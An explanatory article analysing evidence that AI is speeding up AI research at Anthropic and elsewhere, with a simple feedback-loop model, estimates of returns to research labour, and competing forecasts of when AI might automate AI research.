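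*TasteVal* matters because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt that millions of AI researchers would make fast progress. An AI system that gets the same result from fewer experiments eases that shortage. But eight tasks are a small sample, and Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth months of a company's computing power, and METR's rejected test designs suggest AI may be much weaker at that.

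### Does a doubling mean that the loop sustains itself?

AI help could double the speed of progress even if the loop were well below its threshold. Suppose people alone would make one improvement a month, and each improvement makes AI slightly better at research, leading to m more improvements in the next round. If m is 0.5, each improvement people make eventually results in 1/(1 − 0.5), or two, improvements, including the original. Progress then runs at twice its old speed while people keep working, but would die out if they stopped.

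The loop takes several rounds to reach that speed, so an estimate of m depends on how many rounds have passed. If progress has doubled after one round, m is 1. If it has doubled after two rounds, m is about 0.62, and if after six, about 0.5.

Little evidence has been published on how long a round takes. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's loss chart that five or six months separated two of the company's base models in 2026, and cites outside estimates of three or four months for the largest training runs. Updated versions of the same base model can appear more often. METR added GPT-5 to its time-horizon records in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, so OpenAI had released four further versions in about eight months. If Anthropic works at a similar rate, its year of faster progress covers roughly two rounds if each round is a new base model, or six if each is an updated version.

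On this simple model, m at Anthropic averaged 0.5 to 0.6 over the past year, or less if part of the doubling had other causes. That is below the threshold but much closer to it than Naam's estimate, which amounts to an m of 0.1 to 0.2. The average doesn't show whether m changed during the year. If m was 0.3 in the first of two rounds and 0.9 in the second, progress would have sped up about as much as with a steady 0.6, but the loop would now be close to sustaining itself. Two rounds are too few to distinguish a rising m from a steady one.

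Anthropic's safety policy has a different kind of threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. That threshold measures the speed of progress, so m could still be below 1.

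### Returns to research effort

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, this doubling would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.)

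Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Making progress two to three times as fast through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

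Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve, but such reports are weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, and METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The square root makes AI's help look large, but it also weakens the feedback. Chan and colleagues' example used a λ to β ratio of 1.39, and growth accelerates when the ratio is above 1. If labour counts for only half of research effort, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, the ratio falls to about 0.7, and a tenfold increase in labour would give a large speed-up that gradually faded. The ratio would be higher if better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the size of the experiments matters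 a lot.

The available estimates of r, including the one behind that example, use data from years when people did nearly all the research. An update would need to separate the growth of AI labour from that of computing power, and measure how quickly algorithms improved in response. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic and details of the company's bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted both. The public therefore knows much more about how fast progress is than about whether it will keep accelerating.

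Computing power for research is not fixed in practice, either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue pays for more chips, which speed up research even if AI does none of it. Better AI also earns more revenue, which creates another feedback loop, but this one is delayed by the time it takes customers to pay and factories to make the chips. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in AI, but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

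### How forecasters read the evidence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The contributors also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts imply that the two events would be only months apart in many of the futures the contributors consider likely.

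Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Cotra explains how such an estimate can lead to so early a date. Better AI speeds up research, faster research produces better AI, and if this compounds, a "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study in much the same way, while allowing that bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

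The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. The two sides are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. A 20% chance within about two years is high for someone on the slower side of the debate, and the AI Futures Project's lower figure of 35% leaves plenty of room for a later date.

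In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

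Some of these disagreements are about facts. METR and nostalgebraist differ over why Anthropic sped up, and the redacted data could probably settle much of that. Another factual question is how far AI lags behind people at open-ended work. METR's rejected test designs support Kapoor and colleagues, while *TasteVal* suggests that the gap is closing quickly for at least one kind of research judgement. Repeating both tests on the next few models would show whether the chasm is growing.

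The larger disagreement is over what follows from facts that most of them accept. A forecast of 2027 depends on the first doubling in speed leading quickly to another, and a year of data covers too few rounds of feedback to show that it will. The recent speed-up was larger than some researchers expected, which is some reason to take the possibility seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. But those errors are also a reason to distrust confident forecasts in general, including forecasts that the acceleration will compound.

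Kapoor and colleagues are partly answering a different question, because AI's capabilities could take off within a few companies in months while hospitals and courts took years to change how they work. Their argument applies to the takeoff itself only where AI research depends on people and organisations, as it does for now. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause. As long as they do, a round of research will take at least as long as those decisions, although a company in a hurry could hand more of them to AI.
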